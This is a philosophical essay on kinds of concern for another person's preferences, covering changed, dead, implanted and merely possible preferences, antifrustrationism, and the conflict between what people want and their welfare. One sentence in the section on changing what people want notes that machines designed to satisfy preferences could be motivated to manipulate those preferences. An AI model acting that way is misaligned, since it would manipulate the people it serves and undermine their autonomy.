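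Valdman (2007), in *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences*, answers that people own some of their preferences in a stronger sense. Someone can inherit a fortune by accident from an unknown relative, but she has to make a preference her own, and Valdman calls preferences owned in this way autonomous. He contrasts Mary, who wants to paint, with Jim, who prefers detective fiction to biographies. Mary came by her preference in an unsuspicious way, it fits the rest of her character, and she has good reasons for it. Jim's preference has the wrong sort of history, doesn't fit the rest of him, and has no strong reasons behind it. Valdman argues that what makes preferences like Mary's autonomous also makes them worthy of respect, and that the state has a prima facie obligation to help its citizens satisfy them.

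This obligation comes from respect for persons, not concern for their welfare. Valdman even accepts that one state of affairs can be better than another without being better for anybody. He also rejects legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that only people's preferences about their own enjoyment of goods and opportunities deserve political consideration. On Dworkin's view, Ben's wish for the wood would count if he wanted to walk in it, but not if he just thought the town should have one. Valdman thinks individuals have a moral reason to respect other people's autonomous preferences, but he leaves open whether this amounts to an obligation.

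It is difficult to show that respect requires help. A town could respect Ben by giving him a fair hearing and an equal vote, and then build the car park. Valdman's distinction explains well *which* preferences deserve respect, but someone who thinks respect mainly means non-interference could accept it and still deny that anyone has to help.

According to an essay published by Liberty Fund (2024), preferences express a person's continuing decisions about whether to form, keep, revise or drop them, so they are not self-contained items to add up. If so, respecting Ben's preference for the wood includes respecting his decision to drop it. This gives Ann a reason to follow him to the meadow even if she thinks the wood was the better idea.

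Noggle's own proposal ties respect more closely to the individual. He pictures a person's mind as a web, with a few deep commitments near the centre and passing wants at the edge. The central commitments make someone the particular person he is, so respect for him should go mainly to those commitments, whether or not he chose them. Most people, for example, never chose their devotion to their families. If two people apply for the last place in an Irish step-dancing class, one to affirm his Celtic heritage and the other for exercise, Noggle thinks the first has the better claim even if the second wants the place more.

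That seems right about the dancing class, but Noggle's examples mostly pair a serious project with a trivial one, so our judgements may reflect what we think of the projects. In another example, one person wants to go to law school to help the downtrodden and another wants to earn enough for a BMW. Noggle admits that his remarks would need adjusting for someone whose life really did centre on the car. His theory implies that this person's wish deserves as much respect as the other's, and fewer readers would probably agree with that. Still, the proposal fits how friends behave. If Ben grew up under those oaks and has built his working life around protecting woodland, Ann has more reason to help than if he just likes parking in their shade.

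### People as places where value happens

Someone with impersonal concern for satisfaction need not care about anyone. Kantians have long made a similar complaint about utilitarianism. In *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard*, Korsgaard says that for utilitarians people and animals are "just the place where the valuable things happen". Korsgaard's *On the Value of People and Animals* borrows the word "receptacles" from the animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan and applies the charge to theories based on satisfied desire as well as those based on pleasure. On such theories, people have value because their lives can contain satisfaction. Korsgaard's Kantian view reverses the order, so that Ben's satisfaction matters because Ben matters and it matters to him.

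Whether one cares first about the person or about their preferences affects whether one person can replace another. Some utilitarians have argued that it would be all right to kill well-treated farm animals painlessly if equally happy ones replaced them. They exempt humans because humans want to go on living. Korsgaard answers that a replacement human would also want to go on living and would have that desire satisfied, so the total would be the same.

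She adds an argument about compensation. If Ben gives up a small pleasure today for a larger one next year, he is better off in the end. If Ann takes the small pleasure from Ben to give Carla a larger one, Ben gets nothing in return, and Carla made no sacrifice that called for compensation.

Some people who take preferences to be what matters share part of this unease. *Actual Preferences, Actual People* (2009), for example, rejects the idea that wants are "disembodied entities" with moral claims of their own, and holds that preference utilitarians should be concerned with how the lives of particular people go.

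Chappell (2015), in *Value Receptacles*, accepts that the complaint is fair against crude forms of utilitarianism but argues that better forms escape it. He first asks why a utilitarian would relieve the agony of a man called Bob. She might simply want there to be less pain in the world, in which case Bob's benefit is incidental, or she might think pain is bad *because* it is bad for the person in pain. To tell these motives apart, Chappell imagines that she becomes convinced, however strangely, that some pain is good for Bob in itself. She will still want to remove it if she cares about pain as such, but will see no reason to if she cares about pain because of what it does to Bob.

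Chappell then turns to replaceability. Connie the Consequentialist has enough antidote to save only one of two poisoned people, and saving either would do equal good. She looks at their pleading faces and feels completely indifferent, as if choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that she is making a deep moral mistake, because she treats each person as a mere means to a larger total. But he denies that utilitarianism requires this attitude. A utilitarian could value each person's welfare separately, as an end. She would then feel torn between the two, and whichever she saved, she would regret the other's death for that person's sake.

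*Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018) reports an objection from the philosopher Seth Lazar that the mistake is impossible. He argued that total welfare just is everyone's welfare, so nobody could value the total as an end and its parts only as means. An example from Chappell's original paper suggests how somebody could. If Chappell is offered an equally pleasant massage for either foot, he doesn't mind which foot is massaged. The pleasure in one foot is part of his overall pleasure, not a cause of it, but he wants it only for what it adds to the total. Connie could have the same attitude to the two victims, so the mistake is possible.

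Chappell's reply changes what a utilitarian feels and regrets, but not her choices. She will still sacrifice one person's interests for a greater benefit to others. *Separateness of Persons* compares her to an art-lover who values every painting in her collection but would smother a fire with one to save five. This won't reassure anyone who objects to the sacrifice itself, as Korsgaard's point about compensation suggests one might.

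The reply is useful, though, for the attitudes discussed here. If we replace welfare with preferences, someone who treats each person's getting what he prefers as a separate end has owner-referring concern for everybody. Her concern can be as wide as impersonal concern for satisfaction and can support the same choices between the wood and the meadow. But unlike someone with only impersonal concern, she would be sorry for whoever lost.

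Having a separate end for each person is still not quite enough for caring about them, as Darwall's case shows. The clerk could have a file for every person in the town and want each of them, separately, to do well, but not for that person's sake. She would be torn between two files as a collector might be torn between two stamps. Chappell needs these desires to be for each person's sake. He probably assumes that they are, since he writes of harm as regrettable for the person's sake.

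### Sharing someone's ends and promoting their good

Philosophers of love disagree about whether loving someone means trying to do them good. In *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, Stern and Watts describe J. David Velleman's view, modelled on Kantian respect, that love is an attitude to the beloved "but not toward any result at all". They contrast it with Søren Kierkegaard's *Works of Love*, whose title suggests that love involves action. On Velleman's view, Ann's love for Ben would not by itself give her a reason to favour the wood or the meadow, so she would need some further reason to sign his petition.

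Kyla Ebels-Duggan also separates love from care, but on her account love does guide action. In "Against Beneficence" (2008), she argued that loving someone directs us to share that person's ends rather than to promote his good. If Ann shares Ben's end, she works alongside him to keep the wood standing. If she promotes his good, she works to keep it standing only insofar as that would benefit him, and she might get him a holiday instead if that would benefit him more.

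The accounts have different implications when Ben's ends have little to do with his welfare. Suppose he emigrates, still wanting the wood but never hearing of it again. On many theories of welfare, what happens to it makes no difference to how his life goes. Ann could then stop campaigning without neglecting his good, but if she shares his end, she has as much reason to go on as before. The accounts also differ when Ben wants something bad for him, because promoting his good could mean opposing him.

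Sharing an end seems closer to conditional than to owner-referring concern, because the interest Ann shares with Ben is in oaks. Chappell's point about replaceability helps to separate the two kinds of concern. Suppose Ben wants the wood and a new library equally, and Ann can secure only one. If she values only his getting what he prefers, either will do, and she can be as indifferent between them as Chappell is about his feet. If she has taken on both ends, she will be torn, as Ben would be. Ben would probably rather have the second kind of friend, though the first would get him just as much of what he wants.

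The shared-ends account fits love between capable adults best. People also love newborn babies, who have hardly any ends to share, and relatives with advanced dementia, who may no longer be able to say what their ends are. Promoting their good is most of what one can do for them. Darwall's example of the growing child suggests that love can change from promoting someone's good to sharing their ends, and love between adults probably contains some of both.

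### The charge of fetishism

This may seem too roundabout. If Ann values the wood only as a way for Ben to get what he prefers, perhaps she has missed the point of valuing woods. Michael Smith, Pettit's co-author, made a well-known objection of this kind to one account of moral motivation.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith considered someone who changes her mind about which party it would be right to vote for. If she is a good person, she now wants to vote for the other party. One explanation is that she has a standing desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Smith objected that this desire, read *de dicto*, would make everything else she cares about derivative. Good people care directly about honesty, justice and how their children and friends are getting on. Someone who cared about these things only because it was right to do so would have made a fetish of morality.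 Smith compared her to the man in Bernard Williams's example who can save only one of two drowning people and, before saving his wife, reflects that morality permits it. Williams said the man has "one thought too many".

Ann's case has the same form. When Ben changes his mind, her concern switches from the wood to the meadow. A standing desire that he get whatever he prefers would explain the switch. Her concern for either place would then derive from that desire.

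But the analogy fails at an important point. The man's extra thought is objectionable because it comes between him and his wife. Ann cares about the oaks derivatively but about Ben directly, and Smith thinks good people care directly about such things as friends. The charge fits the clerk much better, along with anyone else who wants preferences satisfied without caring whose they are. Chappell also calls a utilitarian "fetishistic" if he wants less pain in the world and treats Bob's being better off as incidental.

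The objection still has some force. A man who goes to all his wife's concerts without enjoying the music is a devoted husband, but she may wish he liked it. His indifference is a disappointment and hardly a moral failing. People don't expect even that much in more distant relationships. The voter who supports her neighbours' swimming pool doesn't have to become interested in swimming.

Smith's own explanation was that the voter, being rational, acquires a new direct desire along with her new judgement. If the same were true of Ann, she would have conditional concern, and would come to value the meadow as an end once Ben preferred it. But the voter has presumably heard arguments for the other party, whereas Ann may learn nothing about what is good in meadows from Ben's change of mind. She may need time to see anything in them, if she ever does. Until then, only her wish for Ben to get what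 he prefers can explain why she helps him.

Ann also needs her general wish about Ben's preferences when she doesn't know what he prefers. Chappell discusses a similar difficulty about a stranger called Harry. People who have no way to pick Harry out can't want his welfare in particular, so Chappell allows them a general desire for the welfare of unknown people, as a placeholder for the separate desires they would form if they knew them. Ann's wish can work in the same way. If the council holds a vote while Ben is away and she knows only that he has a view, she can't yet share his end, but she can call him and ask.

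## What happens when the preference changes, ends or never existed

Calling Ben to ask only works while he is alive and has made up his own mind. Ann's ways of caring come apart most clearly when something happens to the preference itself, as in these cases:

- Ben changes his mind. He wanted the oak wood and now wants the meadow.
- Ben dies, still wanting the wood.
- Ben loses interest in the whole matter, but Carla wants the wood.
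- A hypnotist makes Ben want the meadow instead of the wood.
- The council has approved the meadow, Ben still wants the wood, and Ann has a pill that would make him want the meadow.
- Ann could create a new person whose few wishes the world already meets.

The table gives the verdict that follows from the plainest reading of each attitude.

| Case | Direct concern | Conditional concern | Owner-referring concern | Impersonal concern for satisfaction |
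|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben changes his mind | Ann still wants the wood. | She stops wanting the wood and may come to want the meadow. | She wants the meadow. | She wants the meadow, unless other people's preferences outweigh Ben's. |
| Ben dies | She still wants the wood. | She stops, unless it is enough that he never took his wish back. | She wants the wood if the wishes of the dead count. | She wants the wood if the wishes of the dead count and the living don't outweigh them. |
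| Only Carla wants the wood | She still wants the wood, and would without Carla. | She stops wanting the wood. | She has no reason to want the wood. | She wants the wood, because Carla does. |
| A hypnotist changes Ben's preference | She still wants the wood. | She stops wanting the wood. | She wants the meadow, unless implanted preferences don't count. | She wants the meadow as much as if Ben had come to prefer it by himself. |
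| Ann has the pill | She has no reason to use it. | She has no reason to use it. | She has a reason to use it. | She has a reason to use it. |
| Ann could create a contented person | She has no reason to. | She has no reason to. | She has no reason to. | She has a reason to. |

Direct concern gives the simplest answers because Ann now values the oaks herself and no longer needs to know what Ben thinks or wants. Carla's case shows how conditional concern differs from the attitude of a participant, who adopts everybody's preferences. A participant would keep valuing the wood as long as Carla wanted it, but Ann's conditional concern depends only on what Ben wants. The other cases are harder because the answers depend on which of Ben's preferences count.

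### Old preferences and the wishes of the dead

When Ben changes his mind, owner-referring concern favours the meadow only if his present preferences count and his earlier ones don't. This condition needs an argument, even if it seems obvious, because people often have preferences about the future. If Ben wanted last year for the wood to be standing this year, and it is, then his earlier preference is satisfied.

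Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, asks whether preference utilitarians should give past preferences the same weight as present ones of equal strength. He rejects the objection that nobody can satisfy a preference that no longer exists, because he accepts the philosopher Richard Brandt's account, on which fulfilling a desire only requires that the desired event occur. He adds that we understand perfectly well what it would be to carry out a deathbed wish. People also say they want to give money to Oxfam later, even if by then they have become too selfish to want to.

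A utilitarian could accept this but hold that only the pleasure of getting what one wants has value, and the dead can't feel pleasure. This view would also exclude many preferences of the living. Rønnow-Rasmussen wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he will know it, and he suspects that preferences like this are among those we are least ready to give up.

Giving past preferences full weight also causes problems. Rønnow-Rasmussen gives the example of Tom, who has inherited his childhood home and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister used to oppose a sale strongly but recently came to favour one, though less strongly than she had opposed it. If only strength counts, Tom should keep the house against her present wishes. A more fantastic example compares a world whose inhabitants get the experiences they want with a world where everyone has died but the things they wanted are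 in place. If the dead wanted those things strongly enough, the empty world is better, which Rønnow-Rasmussen finds hard to accept.

The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that some desires are "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". Someone who books a table for Friday probably wants to eat there only if she still feels like it then. If Ben's wish for the wood was conditional in this way, his change of mind cancels it. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that not all desires are. Ben wanted the wood as an end, and he may well have wanted it to stand whatever he later came to think of it.

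He also considers counting past preferences only when they don't conflict with present ones. He objects that satisfying them would then be valuable in some situations but not others, contrary to G. E. Moore's view that anything with intrinsic value has it in every situation. He concludes that preference utilitarianism has a serious problem here. The objection looks weaker if, as he and Rabinowicz argued elsewhere, a thing's final value can depend on its relations to other things.

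Ann doesn't need a theory of intrinsic value to want something for Ben. She may want him to get whatever he last wanted, which favours the meadow if he changes his mind and the wood if he dies without changing it. This also fits how people treat the two cases, since carrying out a dead friend's wish doesn't overrule him, whereas Tom would be overruling his sister in favour of an opinion she has given up. Conditional concern can also survive a death. If the widower valued his wife's roses only while she loved them, he would have stopped tending them after the funeral. More likely, it is enough for him that she loved them until she died.

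### Actual and merely possible preferences

Ann can also ask whether it would have been good for the wood to stand if Ben had never cared about oaks. If her concern is direct, she thinks it would still have been good, but if it is conditional, she apparently has to say that it wouldn't have mattered.

Rabinowicz addressed this question for value in general. Critics object that preference utilitarianism would make unspoilt nature and knowledge worthless if people didn't care about them. He replied that this objection applies only to the satisfaction interpretation. His object interpretation is *actualist*, meaning that what is valuable, even in an imaginary situation, depends on the preferences people actually have. If we want the rainforest to survive even if nobody cared about it, its survival would be valuable in that situation. McNaughton and Garrard point out that, on this view, even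 a world without any preferences could be valuable.

Rabinowicz uses an analogy suggested by the philosopher Krister Bykvist, in which an umbrella is one metre long. If the standard metre had been longer, people would have called the umbrella shorter than a metre. But it would still have been a metre long, because we describe the imaginary situation using our own standard. Similarly, actual preferences can fix what is valuable in situations where people have other preferences.

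Rabinowicz gives two reasons for counting only actual preferences. First, if a participant had to adopt the preferences of hypothetical people when judging hypothetical situations, there would be reason to adopt them when judging the actual one too, and so many possible points of view conflict that they might cancel each other out. Second, we don't mind about the horrors in merely possible worlds, and he asks why we should care about what isn't the case. He admits that the importance of the boundary between the actual and the merely possible may have no further justification.

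Van Roojen objects that actualism can lead to decidedly anti-utilitarian choices. If people in some imagined situation wanted meadows, the actualist would still recommend woods for them because we actually want woods. He finds two reasons to count the object interpretation as utilitarian, but both also favour dropping the restriction to actual preferences.

One idea is that preferences are evidence of value. People make mistakes, so the best evidence is what they would prefer if they were well informed and reasoned properly. But a merely possible person who met these conditions would be as good a judge as an actual one. If all such judges agreed, we would gain nothing by consulting only the actual ones. If they disagreed, van Roojen thinks we should be relativists and not privilege the actual judges.

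The other is his suggestion that what people want may be part of their good. If they had wanted other things, a benevolent person would have wanted those instead. This seems right about kindness. If Ben had always wanted the meadow, it would have been odd for Ann to favour the wood for his sake. Dietz (2023) makes a similar point about welfare in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*. It isn't plausible that buying someone a book would have benefited her if she hadn't wanted it, merely because she wants it in the actual world. Actualism is more plausible about the rainforest, because people who want it to survive don't usually want this for the sake of those who have that desire.

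Actualism would bring conditional concern close to direct concern. Suppose Ann values the wood on condition that Ben prefers it, but considers only his actual preference, even when she judges hypothetical situations in which he lacks it. Since Ben does prefer the wood, she thinks felling the oaks would have been a pity even if he had never noticed them, as she would if her concern were direct.

The two kinds of concern still differ if Ann is wrong about the actual Ben. She might find out that he never cared about oaks and was only being polite to a campaigner. If her concern is direct, she goes on collecting signatures, but if it is conditional, she stops. Rabinowicz allows for something similar in his reply to Danielsson, who objected that value can't depend on preferences if it would stay the same whatever people preferred. Rabinowicz answered that value stays the same relative to our actual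 preferences, but if we take a different set of preferences as the actual one, different things are valuable relative to that set.

A real change of mind can also end Ann's conditional concern, because Ben's new preference is as actual as his old one. She could prevent this by fixing her condition to a date as well, so that it depends only on what he wanted on the day she signed the petition. Nothing he did afterwards could then end her concern, which would differ from direct concern mainly in why she has it.

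### Changing what people want

Anyone who values only satisfaction can change people's preferences instead of the world, as Ann could by persuading Ben. Zinke thinks that this is sometimes right. In one example, a teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that singing lessons won't improve. Her parents should perhaps interest her in painting or sport, or introduce her to punk. In another, a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and one wants to go to the sea while the other wants to go to the mountains. They can both be satisfied only if at least one of them changes their preference.

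The argument doesn't depend on the parents' methods, though these cases seem harmless partly because we imagine gentle ones. One could object that the teenager may also want nobody to interfere with her ambition. Zinke replies that we should then change that preference first. If she has a further preference against changing that one, we should start with the further preference, and if there is no highest one, we should change them all at once. A preference against interference with itself would be harder to handle, but satisfying all her other preferences might outweigh frustrating it.

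This reply shows how little a person's preferences about her own preferences protect her. Zinke accepts that something goes wrong with a *preference adjustment machine*, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for whatever is the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, she now strongly prefers that it did. A theory on which only the amount of satisfaction matters implies that we are obliged to put everyone in the machine, whether or not they like the idea beforehand.

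An obvious restriction is to satisfy people's existing preferences and change them only where satisfying them is impossible. This would allow the parents to interest their daughter in painting but would rule out the machine. Zinke concludes, however, that preference utilitarians probably can't justify such a rule. The reasons for the rule seem to involve autonomy, or being the author of one's own preferences. A theory that values only satisfaction has no natural place for these reasons, so it is incomplete at best. The problem also matters for machines designed to satisfy people's preferences, since they could have an incentive to influence those preferences.

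Ann has the reason that the utilitarian lacks if her concern for Ben's preferences comes from respect for him. Darwall's clerk doesn't have it.

*The Desire Machine* tries to find a restriction within the theory of welfare. It describes a device whose users approve of everything and slide into lethargy, and asks how we should judge a change of desires. If we judge it by a person's old desires, almost any change looks like a mistake, because someone who stops wanting a thing is less likely to bring it about. By that standard, we should have kept our childhood desires. If we judge it by the new desires, those that are easy to satisfy look best, so wanting to take up woodworking is better than wanting to go to Mars, and wanting only what already exists is better still.

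Whether a change in someone's desires is good doesn't seem to depend on whether it makes them more coherent. An adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of the desires she had at five, and Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. Even if coherence explained why one shouldn't use the machine, it wouldn't explain why life goes badly after using it. *The Desire Machine* argues instead that some desires are more fitting than others because their objects are more desirable, and that satisfying a more fitting desire adds more to welfare. Someone who wants everything to be as it is also wants every injustice, which is not a fitting desire. This account rules out using the machine, but it also means that a person's own desires don't fully determine what is good for her.

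### Preferences that someone else created

Dietz looks for a restriction that doesn't require any standard for what people should want. He starts from Brian Barry's reply to Rawls. Rawls had objected that people who value satisfaction must be ready to abandon their attachments whenever other desires would bring more of it. Barry answered that what is good is satisfying the wants people actually have. One can favour satisfying people's desires while being neutral about creating new desires that would be satisfied.

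Two examples support Barry. Parfit imagined injecting someone with a drug that makes her wake every morning with a strong desire for more of it, which she can always satisfy. The philosopher Christoph Fehige imagined painting the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her want the tree to be red. Neither person seems better off. But new desires sometimes do seem to benefit people, as Dietz concedes. Introducing a friend to a hobby she comes to love plausibly benefits her.

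Even someone who agrees with Barry has to decide what to do once the new desire exists. In Dietz's main example, a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of the medieval poem *The Song of Roland*. Perhaps the hypnosis does her no good, but now that she wants the book, getting it seems to benefit her. A bystander who knew the hypnosis was coming could also have done her a favour by ordering the book in advance. Dietz argues that the possible restrictions are all either hard to reconcile with these judgements or have other serious problems.

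*Preferences – an Introduction* (Fehige and Wessels, 1998) mentions brainwashing, drugs, disease and an unfair biography as standard examples of a "fishy history" that people often think undermines a preference's moral standing. If we ignored such preferences, we would have to say that the woman gains nothing from a book she now badly wants. Counting only present desires would give the bystander no reason to order the book, and would give nobody a reason to save for a future they don't yet care about. Asking what she would want after careful, informed reflection may not help either, because an implanted desire could survive it.

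Dietz's own proposal is to ignore a desire only from the perspective of someone whose present choice determines whether it will exist. The hypnotist can't claim to benefit the woman by creating her desire, but the bystander can benefit her by satisfying it. The drawback is that how well her life goes depends on who is judging it and when. Someone with more power over her desires might have to judge her life differently from someone with less.

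This is strange as a theory of welfare, but it is close to how a sensible friend would treat Ben. Ann can refuse to give him the pill, object to the hypnotist, and still support the meadow once he wants it. She doesn't have to give the implanted preference full weight, especially if Ben would be horrified to learn where it came from. But Dietz denies that treating the idea as a purely practical rule avoids its drawbacks. From a bystander's perspective, his proposal also makes the hypnosis look like a benefit if the woman is going to get the book. Likewise, Ann would have to welcome the hypnotist's visit if the council had already approved the meadow.

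### Creating someone who is easy to satisfy

If satisfying a new preference is a gain, it should also be a gain when the preference belongs to a new person. This creates a puzzle for anyone who wants to be considerate towards people who might exist. Suppose Ann has some steel. She can build Clippy, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, or she can make the steel into paperclips herself. If she values satisfied preferences, she has a reason to build Clippy, which will then make paperclips and get some of what it wants. But Ann could make more paperclips if she didn't use any of the steel to build Clippy. Since Clippy wants paperclips and not its own existence, it would wish, once built, that she had made the paperclips instead.

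Ann could make the paperclips without building Clippy, but on the definition of satisfaction used here, this would satisfy nobody, because Clippy would never have the preference. It makes sense only if Ann adopts the objects of merely possible preferences as her own ends. But for every ranking of possible worlds, there is a possible agent with that ranking. One such agent wants as few paperclips as possible. Considering all of them might leave Ann with no reason to do anything, or with reasons to do something bizarre. Rabinowicz excluded hypothetical people because of much the same problem.

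Someone who values satisfying preferences could count only the preferences of agents who come to exist. But if the amount of satisfaction is all that matters, it might be best to fill the universe with tiny agents that want two plus two to equal four.

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, avoids this result by denying that satisfied preferences are a gain, a view he calls *antifrustrationism*. Other things being equal, having a preference and satisfying it is exactly as good as not having the preference, and only frustrated preferences make the world worse. Peter Singer has compared this to a ledger in which a new preference is a debit and satisfying it only cancels the debit. The view explains why giving Kate the pill does not benefit her, even though painting the tree red does help her once she wants it to be red. It also implies that there is no reason to create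 contented people for the sake of their satisfied preferences.

The earlier formula for owner-referring concern fits antifrustrationism. Under that formula, Ann wants it to be true that, for every *p*, if Ben prefers *p*, then *p*. In standard logic, this is true if Ben has no preferences. Giving Ben an extra preference that is already satisfied gets Ann nothing she wants, but she can still get what she wants by removing a frustrated preference. Antifrustrationism therefore doesn't rule out a pill that makes Ben stop caring about the oaks. It also favours the first step of Zinke's machine, which deletes unsatisfied preferences, and is neutral only about the second, which creates satisfied ones.

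The main problem with antifrustrationism is its pessimism. Dietz explains that it implies a perfectly satisfied life is no better for someone than never having been born, and a life with even one frustrated preference is worse. An empty universe would then be better than a utopia in which someone got a single unwanted papercut. Fehige accepts such implications, but few others do. Dietz adds that antifrustrationism doesn't really capture Barry's idea of responding to what people already want, because it treats frustration as bad for people whether or not they care about avoiding it, much as negative hedonism treats pain.

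Antifrustrationism also has trouble explaining why death can be bad for people who have no strong wishes about their future. Dietz's examples are a newborn infant, a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover, each of whom could lose many good years without having any existing preference frustrated. Ann can ignore some of the theory's pessimism, because she doesn't have to decide whether it was good that Ben was born, but this problem still affects her. If Ben were so heartbroken that he no longer wanted anything, antifrustrationism would give Ann no reason to hope that he would start wanting things again.

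## When what someone wants differs from what is good for them

If Ann hopes that the heartbroken Ben will start wanting things again, she is hoping that his life will go well, which is different from hoping that he gets what he wants. Getting what he wants is usually good for him, but it wouldn't be if the meadow he wanted gave him hay fever.

To separate what someone wants from what is good for them, we can rank the ways the world could turn out twice, once by how much the person would prefer each one and once by how well their life would go in it. Suppose Ben has lost touch with his sister and wants her not to suffer, even if he never hears of it. Worlds in which she suffers come lower in the first ranking, but they needn't come lower in the second, because he doesn't feel her pain or know about it.

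The first ranking describes Ben's psychology, while the second depends on a judgement about what makes a life go well. Clippy, the agent that wants only paperclips, could learn all of Ben's preferences in order to trade with him without needing to ask what is good for him, but someone who wants to help Ben for his own sake does seem to need to ask that.

What a person most prefers, all things considered, may not be what is best for her. In *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, Sobel (1998) gives the example of someone who would rather save 10,000 acres of rainforest than get an important boost to her career. We don't normally conclude that saving the rainforest would do more for her welfare. If whatever people most preferred were best for them, nobody could knowingly sacrifice her own welfare for something she cared about more. But Sobel also asks why, if welfare includes only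 part of what matters to a person, other people should attend only to that part, especially if she would rather they didn't.

Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, argues that the idea of welfare is more useful to a person's benefactors than to the person himself. Someone who works to stop Venice from collapsing does it for the sake of Venice. Success would make his life better, but that isn't his reason. A benefactor acts because the man she is helping will benefit, or at least because he wants the result. Scanlon finds it odd for a wealthy benefactor to save Venice for this man's sake, since the reasons to save Venice have nothing to do with him. It makes more sense for her to contribute to his campaign so that it succeeds.

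Even a friend's concern can extend beyond welfare. Scanlon considers a man who has good reason to become an artist or a labour organiser, although his life will go less well as a result, and who needs help to do it. Scanlon thinks the man's friends and family may have reason to help him, but that this may depend on whether they are friends, lovers or parents.

### A dilemma about helping

The difference between the rankings creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to help others for their own sake:

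1. What people would want overall, even after careful and well-informed reflection, can differ from what is good for them.
2. A helper therefore has to choose between aiming at exactly what they would want and aiming at something else, such as their pleasure or their health.
3. If she aims at something else, she will sometimes pass over what they would most want in favour of what she thinks they should have, and so impose her will on them.
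4. If she aims at exactly what they would want, she has to serve any preference that survives reflection, however pointless or cruel.

An example supports the third premise. Suppose Ann can either give Ben a ticket for a luxury cruise or raise by 5 per cent the chance that humanity will one day create a utopia, which he won't live to see. Ben agrees that the cruise would be better for him but asks her to raise the chance of utopia instead. If she books the cruise anyway, for his sake, he will be furious. It is strange to be kind to Ben by going against a wish of his that is informed, harmless and even admirable.

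In a second case, Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob also mostly wants pleasure for Sally. A helper can give five units of pleasure to each of them, or nine units to Sally and none to Bob. If the helper thinks welfare consists in pleasure, she will choose the first option, because it gives them ten units in total rather than nine. Sally and Bob would both choose the second, even after reflection, so only the helper prefers the outcome she chose for their benefit.

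Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, gives a related reason for aiming at what people want. He would want others to satisfy his preferences rather than always make him happier, so he thinks the nicest way to treat them is to satisfy theirs. He calls this basically the Golden Rule.

The helper could promise to give people only things they want at least a little. This is similar to a condition in some theories of welfare, which *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* describes as holding that a thing is good for someone only if it has objective value and the person has a favourable attitude towards it. But suppose a boy badly wants a games console and slightly wants a guide to wildflowers, and his grandmother buys him the guide. He is glad to have it, but she has still followed her own ranking of his wishes instead of his.

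But "imposing her will" seems too strong here. The grandmother has forced nothing on the boy, who is better off than if she had bought him nothing. The phrase fits better when someone would prefer no help at all. If a helper pushed Ben into a machine that gave him constant pleasure but kept him from everything else he cared about, his complaint would be much more serious than the boy's.

### Who decides what is good for people

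The third premise has more force if nothing is good or bad independently of what somebody values, a view often called subjectivism. A helper who believes in objective facts about welfare can answer that she isn't imposing her will on Sally and Bob. If pleasure is what makes lives go well, that is true whatever she likes, and she is only acting on that fact. This leaves the familiar dispute about paternalism. She may also expect that Sally and Bob would agree with her if they reflected long enough.

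A subjectivist can't appeal to such facts. She has considered what lives can contain and chosen pleasure as the thing to give people. If Bob chooses something else, nothing beyond their own preferences makes her right and him wrong. She is like a gardener who plants apple trees for people who would rather have cherry trees, even though apple trees don't make a garden better.

But a helper makes two choices, and the objectivist's answer covers only the first. She decides what is good for people, and she decides to give them that instead of what they want. Ben already agrees that the cruise would be better for him, so facts about his welfare can't settle his disagreement with Ann. Ann would also need the claim that kindness ought to aim at welfare. A subjectivist helper could let Ben's own attitudes determine what is good for him, but she would still be the one choosing to give him that instead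 of what he wants.

### Serving any preference at all

The other half of the dilemma is somewhat appealing at first. Tomasik imagines a universe whose only inhabitants are Chris, who cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy, who cares only about preventing them. Dorothy's conviction is twice as strong as Chris's. Because nothing mattered in this universe before they existed, he finds it natural to give her view twice the weight and build no towers.

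Giving someone what he wants just because he wants it also seems attractive when the favour is small. Suppose a man far away desperately wants the number of tennis balls in a certain box to be even, though he will never find out whether it is. Someone who imagines him hoping and weeping over it may well be happy to add a ball to make the number even. It is harder to believe that she should give up as much for this as she would to cure his illness.

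Suppose distant star systems contain so many agents like Clippy that building paperclip factories would satisfy more preferences, weighted by strength, than saving human lives would. A helper committed to satisfying everyone's preferences would have to build the factories instead of saving the lives, even though the agents would never learn what she had done. Her task would be even stranger if she also had to count the preferences of merely possible agents.

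Sadists make the problem worse. Suppose a great many of them, scattered across the universe, each want someone to suffer in a patch of desert that none of them will ever see or hear about. The victim's wish not to suffer is stronger than any one sadist's wish, but with enough sadists, their combined wishes will outweigh it. Now suppose instead that a crowd wants paperclips to cover the same patch and a lone conservationist wants it to stay sand. If the helper looks only at who prefers what and how strongly, the two cases can be exactly alike. Most people will think the suffering makes a difference, which means they care about something besides satisfying preferences.

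So the first half of the dilemma seems easier to accept. A helper who turns the sadists away has already relied on her own values, and if she can do that, she can admit that she hopes others will have certain kinds of lives. The alternative would also require her to give weight to everyone's will but no special weight to her own, and it isn't clear why she should defer to the paperclip lovers in this way. Tomasik is more sympathetic to the second half. He has strong intuitions on both sides but suspects he may favour satisfying people's idealized preferences, the ones they would have if they were wiser and knew more.

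Accepting the first half has less practical effect than one might fear. Nearly everyone wants to be cured of diseases and protected from violence, so a helper with ordinary values will find plenty of people who want what she offers. She can still strongly favour the games console, and she can trade and cooperate with agents whose aims she doesn't care about. But she has to give up some impartiality, because she will do more for people who share her idea of a good life.

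### Counting only informed preferences

A helper who dislikes this conclusion could go back to satisfying preferences but limit which ones count. Where the limit comes from determines whether she avoids imposing her will.

A helper who acts only on informed preferences seems at first to rely only on the person she is helping. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi defended "preference autonomy", the principle that the ultimate test of what is good for someone can only be his own wants. He distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing.

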